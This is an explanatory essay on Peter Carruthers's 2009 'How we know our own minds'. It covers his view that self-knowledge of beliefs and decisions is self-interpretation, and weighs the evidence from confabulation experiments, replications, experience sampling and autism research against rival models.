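# Peter Carruthers's "How we know our own minds" (2009): the case against introspecting our own beliefs and decisions

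## Four accounts of how people know what they think

*How we know our own minds* (2009) is an article by Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, about how people find out what they believe, judge, want and decide. Carruthers argues that people work out what they believe and have decided by interpreting themselves, with the same mental faculty they use to work out what others think. For beliefs and decisions, he rejects the usual view, held in philosophy and outside it, that each person has a special way of knowing her own thoughts that nobody else can use.

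The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints a long "target article" alongside short commentaries from other researchers and a response by the author. The format suits an argument that draws on child development, psychiatry, animal behaviour and the study of reasoning, because specialists in each field could say where they thought it went wrong. Carruthers kept his main thesis in his response, *Mindreading underlies metacognition* (2009).

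A woman waiting for a bus decides to walk home. A friend phones and asks what she is doing, and she answers at once that she has decided to walk. She does not seem to consult any evidence, whereas a stranger at the stop would have to infer her decision from seeing her look at the timetable, sigh and set off down the road. Carruthers claims that she relies on evidence too, but interprets it so fast that she does not realise she is doing so. She has more evidence than the stranger because she may also have pictured the route or silently said "oh, I'll walk".

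Believing, judging, intending and deciding are propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content a sentence can express, such as the belief that the bus is late. Mindreading, also called theory of mind, means attributing mental states to other people. Metacognition, as Carruthers uses the word, means representing one's own mental states as mental states. Many psychologists use it more broadly for any monitoring and control of one's own thinking, such as a student's sense that a chapter needs another read.

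Introspection is the key term, and Carruthers defines it broadly as any reliable way of forming beliefs about one's own mental states that is not self-interpretation and differs in kind from how one learns about other minds. Self-interpretation is working out one's own mental state from evidence such as behaviour, circumstances, imagery, feelings and inner speech. Introspection in this sense doesn't require inner perception, special certainty or conscious effort, so even a simple mechanism that copied beliefs into reports would count. This breadth makes Carruthers's case harder to establish, because he has to deny every such route and not only the traditional idea that the mind observes itself. His case also depends heavily on what counts as interpretation, which several of his critics challenged.

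### The four models

Three of the four accounts that Carruthers compares make room for introspection of propositional attitudes.

In their book *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that people use separate mechanisms to understand other minds and to know their own. They point out that understanding others takes a good deal of information about how minds work, while knowing one's own beliefs could take very little. A mechanism would only have to take the belief that it is raining and add the mental equivalent of "I believe that" to the front of it. If something so simple would be enough, it is hard to see why people should have to infer their own beliefs.

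A simpler account has a single faculty with two kinds of input. Uta Frith and Francesca Happé suggested something like it in a 1999 paper on self-consciousness in autism, though they did not develop it into a full theory. The faculty holds concepts such as belief and desire, and it receives information about other people through the senses and information about oneself through an inner channel. The word "believe" seems to mean the same thing in "she believes it" and "I believe it", as one would expect if one faculty handles both. The account also fits the common impression that people know their own thoughts without having to infer them from evidence.

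Alvin Goldman makes introspection the foundation of mindreading. In *Simulating Minds* (2006) he argues that people understand others largely by simulation. A chess player who wants to predict his opponent's move can pretend to have her beliefs and goals, let his own decision-making run on them, and attribute the resulting decision to her. He needs no theory of chess players to do this, but he must notice which decision he reached and recognise it as a decision, so he must already be able to introspect.

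Carruthers reverses that order. On his mindreading-is-prior model, metacognition is mindreading turned on oneself. The model's first advantage is simplicity, because everyone agrees that people can interpret others and the model adds no further mechanism. It also easily explains why people sometimes confabulate, giving a false account of their own reasons without knowing that they made it up.

The models differ in which dissociations they allow, that is, cases in which one capacity fails while another stays intact. Researchers take such cases as evidence that the two capacities depend on different mechanisms.

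| Model | Route to one's own attitudes | Dissociations it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms (Nichols and Stich) | A separate self-monitoring mechanism | Both: mindreading without metacognition, and metacognition without mindreading |
| One mechanism, two modes of access (suggested by Frith and Happé) | The mindreading faculty, through an inner channel | Mindreading without introspection, if the inner channel fails; damage to the faculty itself harms both |
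| Metacognition is prior (Goldman) | Introspection, on which mindreading then draws | Metacognition without mindreading, but never the reverse |
| Mindreading is prior (Carruthers) | Mindreading turned on oneself | Neither |

The last row is the riskiest, because one clear case in either direction would count heavily against it. Researchers have looked for such cases mainly in autism and schizophrenia.

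### What reaches the mindreading faculty

To explain how the mindreading-is-prior model could work, Carruthers borrows the idea of global broadcasting from the psychologist Bernard Baars. When someone attends to a sight or a sound, the brain makes it available to all the systems that form judgments and desires, store memories and make decisions. The mindreading faculty must be one of the systems that receive this broadcast, because nobody could tell that a child is frightened without seeing her face or hearing her voice.

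Picturing a kitchen uses much of the same visual machinery as seeing one, and the brain broadcasts the mental image in the same way. Carruthers treats inner speech, the sentences people silently rehearse, as a kind of auditory imagery, so it reaches the mindreading faculty too. People can therefore introspect their perceptions and images. When a man looks at a cup, his mindreading faculty receives the visual experience itself and can produce the judgment "I see a cup" directly. To learn that his wife sees the cup, he would have to consider where her eyes are pointing.

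Beliefs and decisions are different because they are outputs of the systems that receive the broadcast. Suppose the cup is half full, and the man judges that his guest left in a hurry and decides to ring her. The judgment goes to memory and further reasoning, and the decision goes to the systems that plan and carry out action. In Carruthers's account, the brain broadcasts neither of them, and the mindreading faculty has no other direct access to them. It receives only their effects, such as a hand moving towards the phone, an image of the guest's face, or a silent "I'd better ring". It infers the decision from these, much as it would infer somebody else's.

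Carruthers exempts perceptual judgments from his thesis. Perception comes with concepts already attached, so the man sees a cup, not a white shape that he then classifies. If the brain binds the concept into the perception, it broadcasts both together, and the mindreading faculty receives the judgment that there is a cup on the table. The judgment about the guest's hurry is not exempt because it goes beyond anything in view.

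Carruthers argues from function that the mindreading faculty receives no input from the decision system. If the faculty evolved for dealing with other people, it needed sensory information about them but did not need a connection to its owner's decisions. The argument rests on this evolutionary account, not on anatomy, and is only as good as the account.

Carruthers also denies that the feeling of direct access is evidence against him. He proposes that the mindreading faculty uses a simplified model of minds, in which people just know what they are thinking. This model would be useful even if false, because the faculty would not have to check, each time someone states an opinion, whether that person has interpreted herself correctly. It would also make self-knowledge feel direct whether or not it was. This explanation seems right, but it only answers one argument for introspection and is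 not evidence against it.

Carruthers accepts that people can introspect their perceptions, which separates him from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who had defended a stronger version of the idea in the same journal in 1993. Gopnik held that children build up a theory of the mind and apply it to themselves and others alike, and that the sense of knowing one's own mental states at first hand is an illusion. Carruthers confines the illusion to propositional attitudes. He admits that this blurs the boundary between his account and the model of Frith and Happé, because for perceptions and images his account also has one mechanism with two modes of access. The mindreading faculty infers other people's experiences from their behaviour and receives its owner's experiences directly. The two models differ only over whether people also have direct access to their own beliefs, judgments and decisions.

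Goldman described a case that seems to show that people must have a way of knowing their own decisions that observers lack. A man sitting in his living room decides to fetch a book from another room. He knows straight away what he has decided, though he has not moved and nothing in the room points to the book. A hidden observer with excellent mindreading skills would not know what the man had decided. If the man's only method were the observer's method, he should not know either.

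Carruthers replies that the man uses the same method as the observer but has evidence the observer lacks. The man may have pictured the book or its place on the shelf, or said to himself that he ought to look something up. He remembers what he was thinking about a minute ago. Once he gets up, he feels himself moving and can use all of this to explain the movement. The observer might explain it nearly as well if he had a record of the man's images and inner speech.

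The reply works only if the man always has something of this kind to interpret. If someone could know a decision with no image, inner sentence or telling circumstances, that would count against the architecture, and some people do say that they have thoughts without words or pictures. The quality of the extra evidence is a separate worry. Carruthers suggests that additional sensory information might keep self-knowledge more reliable than knowledge of others, but Timothy Allen and May conclude in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?* that his theory cannot clearly secure this. It would be difficult to do so because more evidence helps only when it is a good guide, and a passing image of a book fits an idle wish as well as a decision.

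### Saying what one thinks

A second apparent difficulty is that people report their thoughts fluently. If a woman can say what she believes as soon as someone asks, it seems some part of her must have found the belief and identified it as hers.

Carruthers answers that expressing a belief differs from reporting that one has it. Suppose someone asks a woman when the Battle of Hastings took place, and she says, "1066, I believe." The question prompts a memory search that yields a date, and the speech system puts the date into words. None of these steps requires her to form a belief about her belief. The phrase "I believe" softens the claim, as "probably" would, although it looks like a report on her mental state. The speech system can draw on her beliefs even if the mindreading faculty has no access to them.

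She then hears her own words, whether spoken aloud or silently. They are broadcast like any other sound, and the mindreading faculty can take them as evidence that she believes the battle took place in 1066. On this account, self-knowledge comes after the sentence, where most philosophers would have put it before.

One objection to this is that if people interpret their own sentences the way they interpret other people's, their own should often be unclear to them too. Yet somebody who thinks "I must get to the bank" never wonders whether she meant a financial bank or a riverbank. Carruthers replies that the language system selects whichever meaning is most active at the time. She was thinking about money when she produced the sentence, so the financial sense of "bank" was already active, and she interpreted the word in that sense without having to choose between meanings.

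The explanation is good, but accepting it means conceding that she interprets her words correctly because of activity left over from the thought she is interpreting, which no listener has. A defender of introspection could say that introspection requires only a reliable causal link from a thought to a belief about it. Carruthers can answer that ordinary conversation is similar, because a listener who has just been discussing her overdraft will also hear "bank" in the financial sense without noticing the ambiguity. The leftover activity also helps only with the meaning of the words, and "I must get to the bank" could still express a decision, a worry or a half-hearted reminder.

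### Whether the architecture holds up

Some commentators thought that Carruthers gave the mindreading faculty too little access to its owner's mind. Others thought that he gave it too much.

The argument for more access starts from what it takes to predict other people. To predict what a colleague will do, a person must draw on her own beliefs about the world. She may expect him to avoid the main road, for example, because she believes that it is closed and that he reads the local news. People assume that others share their beliefs about plain facts unless they have some reason to think otherwise. The psychologists Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek concluded that the mindreading faculty must have access to one's beliefs, and should therefore be able to attribute them to oneself without interpretation. They saw this as a friendly amendment, since a single faculty would still use the same information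 for self and other. The philosopher Robert Lurz made the related point that Carruthers's reason for giving the faculty access to perceptions, that mindreading needs them, applies to thoughts too, because mindreading also needs beliefs.

Carruthers's defence depends on the difference between using a belief and representing it as one's own. The mindreading faculty may well use stored information when it interprets somebody, such as the information that the main road is closed. But it does not receive the information that its owner *believes* the road is closed, and only that would be metacognition.

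The distinction is sound but narrow. A faculty that has the information and the concept of belief needs only a rule for adding "I believe that" to whatever memory supplies, which is nearly the mechanism Nichols and Stich proposed. Carruthers has to hold that the faculty uses no such rule, and the architecture alone does not show this. But Friedman and Petrashek's argument covers only settled beliefs about matters of fact, because those are what one needs to interpret other people. Predicting a colleague's route does not require access to one's own decisions or to the judgment one is currently forming, and these are the states Carruthers most insists we cannot introspect.

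From the other side, David Pereplyotchik and Peter Langland-Hassan questioned Carruthers's exemption of perceptions from interpretation. A visual experience of a cup represents a cup, but nothing in it marks it as seeing rather than imagining or remembering. To arrive at "I see a cup", the mindreading faculty must classify the state, and that looks like quick, easy interpretation. Langland-Hassan argued that the mechanism Carruthers describes for reading other people's minds can account for all self-knowledge, with no distinct introspective access. That would bring Carruthers close to Gopnik's position.

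Carruthers accepts that we can introspect our own experiences. Classifying an experience is not self-interpretation in his sense, because the faculty receives the experience itself as input and needs no evidence about behaviour or circumstances. It also differs in kind from finding out what somebody else sees, since no one receives another person's visual experiences. This access therefore meets both conditions of his definition of introspection. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "interpretation". If his critics are right, we don't introspect our experiences either, but his conclusion about beliefs and decisions is unaffected.

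Dominic Murphy suggested instead that people often learn what they believe by looking at the world. The idea comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that someone asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war does not examine himself, but considers the same things he would if asked whether there will be a war, such as treaties, armies and quarrels between states. Murphy agreed with Carruthers that people have no special device for reading their own minds, but he objected to putting a single mindreading system in its place, because he thought people come to understand themselves in many ways.

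Evans's procedure is awkward for Carruthers because it does not look like self-interpretation, and nobody would normally use it to discover a stranger's opinions. On the broad definition, it might pass as introspection. Carruthers can agree that people answer such questions by thinking about the world. On his account, someone who considers treaties and armies comes to judge that war is unlikely, but does not yet know that they judge so. To know this, they must express the judgment in a form available to the mindreading faculty, as they do when they say, aloud or silently, "No, I don't think so." The account of "1066, I believe" then applies unchanged. Evans's method is also limited as a way of discovering what one already thought. A man who had never considered the question will make up his mind on the spot, so he will learn what he believes now but nothing about what he believed a minute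 ago.

### The 2011 book

Carruthers expanded the argument in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) and renamed it the Interpretive Sensory-Access (ISA) theory. It still holds that a single faculty attributes attitudes to oneself and to others, receives only sensory information, and reaches everyone's attitudes by interpretation. "Sensory" here includes imagery and inner speech. Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, describes the book as holding that people have non-interpretive access to their affective states as well as their sensory ones, so they can introspect both.

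Carruthers also began to write of "transparent" access instead of "introspection". According to Alex Byrne's review of *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defined this as "access to mental states that isn't interpretive". Byrne warns that much of the literature on self-knowledge uses the word differently. There it usually refers to Evans's procedure of answering whether one believes something by considering whether it is true, so a reader of both literatures can easily confuse the two claims.

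The larger change is that, while the 2009 article compares four models from cognitive science, the book also argues against philosophical theories of self-knowledge. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Ex Libris, Carruthers denies that these theories occupy a separate "explanatory space" that scientific findings cannot reach. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), a summary he wrote for an online discussion, he says such theories start from the assumptions that people know their own thoughts with much more certainty than other people's, and that outsiders normally cannot challenge this knowledge. He thinks evidence from across cognitive science counts against both assumptions.

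He closed that discussion by calling the dispute "almost entirely empirical". Carruthers (2011) wrote that his case is an inference to the best explanation, and that how well each theory accommodates the whole body of evidence matters more than how well he can answer individual counterexamples.

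## What confabulation shows about self-knowledge

Much of Carruthers's evidence comes from people who sincerely misreport what they think or intend. In his opening case, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga tested a man whose severe epilepsy had been treated by cutting the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain. After this surgery, each half receives visual information only from one side of the point the patient is looking at. Gazzaniga flashed the word "Walk!" to the right half, which could understand simple words but could not speak. The man stood up and started to leave. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, he said he was going to the house to get a Coke. This answer came from the left half of his brain, which had not received the word.

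The split-brain patient answered without hesitation, as if reporting a plan. Patients like him know about their operation and its effects, yet they don't say that the other half of the brain must have seen something. Carruthers concludes that interpreting oneself can feel just like introspecting. If so, feeling that one is introspecting is not evidence that anyone does, even people with intact brains.

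A defender of introspection could say that the left half of the man's brain formed a real intention to get a Coke as soon as it registered that his body was walking. The case can't rule this out. But the man spoke as though he already had the intention when he stood up, and he noticed nothing odd about how it arose.

The rest of the argument is about simplicity. The mindreading faculty's simplified model of minds already explains why self-knowledge feels direct, and everyone in the debate agrees that people sometimes interpret themselves. Carruthers therefore thinks that his account should be accepted by default, because his opponents add a further mechanism and can no longer cite that feeling as evidence for it.

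This is a fair way to assign the burden of proof, but by itself it gives Carruthers's view only weak support. The extra mechanism that Nichols and Stich proposed is tiny, so a theory without it is only slightly simpler. The case of one split-brain patient shows that the feeling can mislead, but not that it usually does. Carruthers needs cases in which ordinary people are wrong about their own attitudes.

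### Which mistakes count

Carruthers sets aside much of the best-known research, which shows people being wrong about what caused their behaviour, because no serious defender of introspection claims that people can observe causes in their own minds. In another of Gazzaniga's tests, for example, a patient's right hemisphere saw a snowy scene and chose a picture of a shovel, while his left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw. He explained that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, but he was wrong about what had caused his choice. Carruthers also excludes reports that people give long after the event, since they may have forgotten. He relies instead on mistakes about attitudes that people have now or had a moment ago.

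The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon tights was the best. 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left, and 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

Those denials concern a cause, so they don't help Carruthers. He is interested in the shoppers' claim that they had found their pair softer or better made. On his reading, they were attributing to themselves a judgment they had never made. But shoppers who examined the right-hand pair last may really have judged it softer, in which case they reported their judgment correctly and were ignorant only of its cause. The experiment doesn't show which happened.

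Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) asked people to move either index finger when they heard a click. The click came from a magnetic coil that stimulated the motor area on one side of the brain. When people responded quickly, the stimulation made them more likely to move the finger on the opposite side of the body, though they felt they had chosen freely. A later study by Young Sohn, Alain Kaelin-Lang and Mark Hallett (2003), the last of whom had been on the original team, did not find that magnetic stimulation biased the choice. Even if the effect is real, the magnet may have influenced the decision itself, and the participants may then have been right that they had decided.

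An experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) makes this explanation harder to give. A participant and a confederate of the experimenters together moved a cursor over a screen of small pictures, stopping about every half minute. On some trials the confederate forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the participant heard the word "swan" through headphones before or after the stop. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they heard the word a few seconds before it than if they heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

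Here the experimenters knew who had stopped the cursor. The participants seem to have inferred their intention from timing, much as an observer would. But the effect was modest. Even with the best timing, the average rating was only somewhat above the midpoint of a scale from letting the stop happen to intending it. Their uncertainty about whether they or a partner had stopped a shared cursor is very different from the confidence of a man who calmly explains that he wants a Coke.

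### Essays, nods and switched photographs

Studies using counter-attitudinal essays once looked like much stronger evidence, because researchers could measure what people believed beforehand. In these studies, students write in favour of something they oppose, typically higher tuition fees, and then say what they think of it. In early versions, some students received a large payment and others a small one. In later versions, researchers reminded some students that they were free to refuse and simply told others to write. Researchers usually found that students who had written freely, or for very little money, became more favourable to the policy.

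Self-interpretation would predict this. A student who chooses to argue for higher fees seems to give a sign of what she believes, while one who argues for them because she was told to does not. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that the students inferred their opinions from their own behaviour in this way. If they had direct access to their opinions, the amount of choice shouldn't matter.

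In the largest test of the effect so far, the amount of choice made almost no difference to students' attitudes. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten people in each condition and found a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. In the replication, students who had a choice felt freer to refuse than students who did not (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale). But the two groups' average attitudes after the essay were 2.60 and 2.66 respectively, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Both groups were less opposed to the policy than students who had written on a neutral topic.

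Critics replied that the students in the low-choice group had felt too free. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the group's average rating was near the midpoint of the scale, so many of the students may have felt responsible for what they wrote. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accepted that this rating was higher than in most earlier studies. But they found nine studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers had counted those results as support for the theory. The earlier literature is also weak in general, because most of the studies Sleegers and colleagues listed had fewer than 25 people per condition and none was preregistered.

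In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the replication data using how free each student said they had felt, rather than their assigned group. Among students who had argued against their own view, those who felt freer ended up more favourable to the policy. That would fit Carruthers's account, but students with strong opinions may both feel less free when they write against them and be less likely to change their minds.

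The loss of support for the effect of choice matters more to Carruthers's argument than the surviving effect of writing the essay. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may come to dislike the idea less, and she could then introspect an opinion that has really changed. Feelings may also matter. Two small studies in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2018) found that students who felt more positive about writing the essay shifted their attitudes more, and those who felt more negative shifted less. All of these students believed they had a choice, so the studies cannot restore support for the effect of choice. The essay experiments no longer give Carruthers good evidence that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, though a large study that varied payment, or that made students feel really unfree,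 could change this.

Carruthers next discusses a study by Gary Wells and Richard Petty (1980), who told students that they were testing whether headphones stayed comfortable when the wearer moved. Students who nodded while listening to an editorial agreed with it more than students who shook their heads, as if they had taken their own nods for agreement. But Pablo Briñol and Petty (2003) found that this held only when the arguments were strong, and that when the arguments were weak, students who nodded agreed less than those who shook their heads. Briñol and Petty concluded that nodding makes people more confident in their own thoughts, which are mostly objections when the argument is weak.

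Carruthers can accommodate this. A listener who nods while silently saying "what rubbish" gives her mindreading faculty evidence that she agrees with her own criticism. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a nod can count as agreement with the speaker or with oneself, depending on which fits the result.

Studies of choice blindness have held up better. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed about a quarter of the switches at most. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and sometimes praised a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Researchers have since found the same thing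 with shoppers tasting jam and tea.

Much of this evidence doesn't count by Carruthers's own rules, since it concerns reasons for a choice and depends on remembering a face. A follow-up by Lars Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) comes closer to what he needs. They asked people how far they agreed with various moral statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two of them and asked people to explain their answers. More than two-thirds accepted at least one of the reversed answers, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. Someone with direct access to her opinions ought to notice that the answers on the page now contradict them. Perhaps people had no firm view on those statements, but that would mean they can defend a firm-sounding opinion without having one.

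### Keeping introspection and accepting the errors

A defender of introspection can accept all these findings and say that people make up an attitude only when they have none. On this view, the shoppers invented an opinion about the tights because they didn't have one. But if introspection worked, people without an attitude should notice that and say they don't know. Carruthers could once also point to the essay writers, who did have an attitude, which the researchers had measured in advance. The replication has weakened that reply, and the reversed moral survey is now a better counterexample.

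Goldman replies that people normally introspect, and interpret themselves when introspection gives them nothing to go on. Carruthers objects that this explains little without an account of when people use each method and why they never notice switching between them. He also argues that his own model predicts that people will be wrong about themselves when the available evidence would mislead an observer too, as with the man who found himself walking to the door.

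The prediction is good, and several of the experiments fit it. But psychologists design these experiments to produce mistakes, so they provide very little evidence about how people know their own minds the rest of the time. If Goldman is right, ordinary successes come from introspection, and nobody has reported them because they are unremarkable. Confabulation makes the two-method view look less parsimonious but doesn't refute it.

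Another possible defence is that people can introspect their conscious attitudes and must infer only their unconscious ones. The idea draws on the common distinction between System 1, which is fast and mostly unconscious, and System 2, the slow reasoning that people carry out in inner speech and images. If a woman says silently to herself, "Polar bears are endangered," she is aware of the sentence, and it seems natural to say that she is also aware of judging that polar bears are endangered.

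Carruthers denies that a sentence said silently to oneself is a judgment. When someone judges that polar bears are endangered, the information goes straight into memory and can guide her plans. The silent sentence doesn't do this by itself. Her brain broadcasts it, her mindreading faculty interprets it as something she means, and she comes to believe that she holds that opinion. She may then act accordingly because she wants to be consistent. The sentence may also express a judgment she had already made unconsciously. Either way, she is aware of something that comes before or after the judgment. He says the same of decisions, since "I'll give some money" leads to a donation only if she also wants to do what she has told herself she will do.

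The philosopher Keith Frankish replied by comparing a conscious decision to a boardroom vote. When a company's directors vote to close a factory, their vote is the company's decision, even though nothing happens until the managers hear about it and choose to carry it out. Frankish thinks a sentence in inner speech can likewise be a conscious decision, even though it takes effect through a great deal of unconscious processing. Carruthers already accepts that people have introspective access to their inner speech, so on Frankish's view they would also have introspective access to their conscious thoughts.

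Carruthers answers that a decision has to settle what to do. After the woman tells herself that she will give some money, the matter isn't settled until her unconscious reasoning has taken account of what she said and of her wish to keep to it. Frankish can say that this is also true of the company, whose managers might refuse. To that extent, the dispute is about which event to call a "decision".

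A better argument for Carruthers is that, even if some silent sentences are judgments, access to inner speech alone doesn't let the woman know which ones are. The same words could be a judgment, a remembered headline or a line she is practising for a talk. To know that she has made a judgment, she must know which of these they are, and Frankish needs her to know this without interpreting the sentence.

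### How sure people are

Brian Fiala and Nichols objected to the claim that confabulating feels the same as introspecting. They pointed out that people who confabulate often sound unsure. Some split-brain patients say "I dunno" before offering an explanation, but nobody says that when asked whether she thinks Paris is in France. If confidence differs, people may be using different methods when they confabulate and when they introspect, and may be partly aware of it.

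Carruthers answers that his model also predicts differences in confidence. Someone with plenty of clear evidence about herself should be sure, and someone with very little should hesitate. His argument also requires only that some people confabulate confidently, as the man on his way to get a Coke seems to have done. The face-switching study is better evidence than either side's anecdotes, because Johansson and colleagues compared what people said about real and switched choices. They found no difference in how certain people sounded. So the objection holds for some cases but not for confabulation in general.

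Petty and Briñol, whose experiments Carruthers had used, thought he had drawn too sharp a distinction. They proposed a continuum on which some self-attributions need hardly any interpretation and others need a lot. For example, knowing that one dislikes a certain food is much easier than knowing whether one is ready to marry.

Carruthers can accept that the amount of interpretation varies along a continuum, since his claim is that it never falls to zero for beliefs and decisions. The easiest examples also tend to involve likes and dislikes, which people can often feel, and by 2011 he allowed direct access to feelings. But the proposed continuum makes his claim harder to test, because it is much easier to distinguish a lot of interpretation from a little in an experiment than to distinguish a little from none.

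### Thoughts without words or pictures

Carruthers's model also predicts that nobody can tell what they themselves are thinking without some sensory or behavioural evidence. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected reports that seem to show people doing this without such evidence. His participants carry a device that beeps at random moments during the day. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it, and Hurlburt questions them closely about their notes, usually within a day.

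Many participants in Hurlburt's studies report what he calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought with no words or images. In a study of 30 students by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), it appeared in about a fifth of the samples. One woman was wondering whether the friend coming to collect her would bring his car or his truck, without saying this to herself or picturing either vehicle.

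Carruthers replies that people's surroundings and behaviour often provide enough evidence to infer what they are thinking. If someone is standing in front of a shelf of breakfast cereals when the device beeps, an observer would guess that she is wondering which one to buy, and she can infer the same about herself. She would do this so quickly that the thought would seem to have been there, wordless, before the beep.

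This explanation works well for the cereal but less well for the truck. An observer who knew that the woman was waiting for a lift might guess that she was thinking about her friend, but probably not about which vehicle he would bring. Carruthers has to suppose that she had more evidence, such as a memory of what she had been thinking a moment earlier or an image too faint to report. He may be right, but if he can always suppose this, the reports cannot count against his view. A fairer test would give strangers everything a participant could see, hear, feel and remember at the beep, except the thought itself, and measure how often they could name that thought.

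Hurlburt, who collected the reports of unsymbolized thinking, did not think they were a problem for Carruthers. In his commentary on the article, he wrote that such thinking may have sensory aspects even though it has no words or images, so it need not be a case of knowing a thought without sensory evidence. He added that his sampling work supports Carruthers's position, since people are often badly wrong about their own inner lives until they have practiced describing them. However, his conclusion that the reports are not a problem depends on his view that wordless thoughts have a sensory side, and many people who report such thoughts notice none.

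## Evidence from autism, schizophrenia, children and animals

If one faculty handles both self-knowledge and knowledge of other people, neither ability should fail alone. This is hard to test cleanly because few people lack either ability altogether, so researchers mostly have to judge which is more impaired, using different tests for each.

### Autism

Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others think, so autism is the obvious place to look for self-knowledge without mindreading. Nichols and Stich thought they had found it in a study by Hurlburt, Happé and Frith (1994), which used Hurlburt's beeper method with three men with Asperger syndrome. The men could say what was in their minds, and mostly described visual images.

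Carruthers objected that the three men's mindreading was impaired, not absent, so his model doesn't predict that they would be unable to describe themselves. Their reports of pictures are also consistent with his view, since he thinks people can introspect images, and they provide little evidence about whether anyone can introspect a belief.

Nichols and Stich also cited Farrant, Boucher and Blades (1999), who tested what autistic children understood about their own memories. They asked, for example, what a child had done to help herself remember a string of numbers. The autistic children did about as well as the comparison children, though they did worse on mindreading tests. Carruthers doubted that answering such questions requires introspection. A child who says she listened carefully or repeated the numbers may simply remember doing so, or teachers may have told her that this is how one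 remembers things.

Carruthers cited other studies in which autistic children did have trouble with their own mental states. Wendy Phillips, Simon Baron-Cohen and Michael Rutter (1998) had children fire a toy ray gun at cans, some of which held prizes. Each child first said which can she was aiming for, and the experimenters secretly controlled which one fell. When the wrong can fell and it held a prize, autistic children were more likely than other children to say they had meant to hit it.

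James Russell and Elisabeth Hill (2001) repeated the ray-gun task and did not find the difference. But David Williams and Happé later found a similar problem using simpler methods. Autistic participants were less likely than others to recognise that they had not intended their own knee-jerk reflex, and those who did badly on this task also tended to do badly on tests of understanding false beliefs. The evidence that autistic people have trouble recognising their own intentions is therefore stronger than the ray-gun study alone would suggest, though still mixed.

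In a study by Kazak, Collis and Lewis (1997), children had to say whether they knew what was in a box or were only guessing, and to say the same about another person. Autistic children did worse than comparison children on both questions. Carruthers's model predicts this, but so does Frith and Happé's, in which people use a single faculty to understand their own minds and other people's, and that faculty receives information about their own beliefs through an inner channel. Damage to the faculty would impair both abilities whether or not the channel exists. The joint impairment is therefore evidence against separate mechanisms, but it doesn't show whether people introspect their beliefs.

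Even the case against separate mechanisms is inconclusive. Mikołaj Hernik and colleagues pointed out that people might have two interpretative systems, one for themselves and one for others. If autism affected both, the results would be the same.

Several commentators thought the autism evidence favoured the inner channel. Williams, Lind and Happé (2009), in *Metacognition may be more impaired than mindreading in autism*, like Carruthers, rejected both separate mechanisms and Goldman's view that introspection comes first. But if autistic people know even less about their own minds than about other people's, they may have a specific impairment in self-knowledge, which a faulty inner channel would explain. Zinck, Lodahl and Frith (2009), in *Making a case for introspection*, also preferred one mechanism with different access to self and other.

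Michael Lombardo, Bhismadev Chakrabarti and Simon Baron-Cohen gave figures for such a gap. Autistic adults differed from non-autistic adults by 1.40 standard deviations in understanding their own emotions, but by only 0.61 in understanding other people's. The researchers agreed that people use shared machinery for both. But they thought these figures, along with brain imaging and research on how people understand those unlike themselves, pointed to something more complicated than a single faculty that works the same way in everyone.

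The gap is large, but the two figures come from different tests, and one test may be better at detecting differences between the groups. Both figures also concern emotions, which Carruthers had exempted from his thesis by 2011, so trouble with one's own emotions could be a failure of introspection as he understands it.

Even if the same gap appeared for beliefs, Carruthers could explain it by differences in the evidence autistic people have about themselves and about others. Parents and teachers spend years explaining other people's behaviour to autistic children, and hardly any time explaining the children's own thoughts to them. An autistic person may also have less inner speech to interpret, or use it differently. On the inner-channel model, damage to the shared faculty alone should not make self-knowledge worse than knowledge of others, so its defenders would have to suppose that autism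 damages the channel as well.

A better way to compare the models is to vary the evidence people have about themselves. In a standard test, a child sees a sweet packet, says it contains sweets, and then finds pencils inside. The experimenter asks what she thought was in it before she opened it. She can pass by remembering what she said. Williams and Happé (2009) prevented this by asking children to fetch a sticking plaster. The children went to a plaster box without saying what they expected to find, and discovered that it held something else. Autistic children found it harder to report their earlier belief in this version than in the standard one, while other children did equally well in both.

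This suggests that some autistic children had been passing the standard test by remembering their own words, which is a simple form of self-interpretation. The other children may have introspected a belief, or they may have remembered picturing a plaster and inferred the belief from that.

### Confidence and mindreading since 2009

Newer studies measure how well people can tell when they are right. A participant makes a long series of judgments, such as which of two faces she saw earlier, and rates her confidence in each. Researchers call her metacognition accurate if her confidence is high when she is right and low when she is wrong. She can guess often and still have accurate metacognition, as long as she knows when she is guessing.

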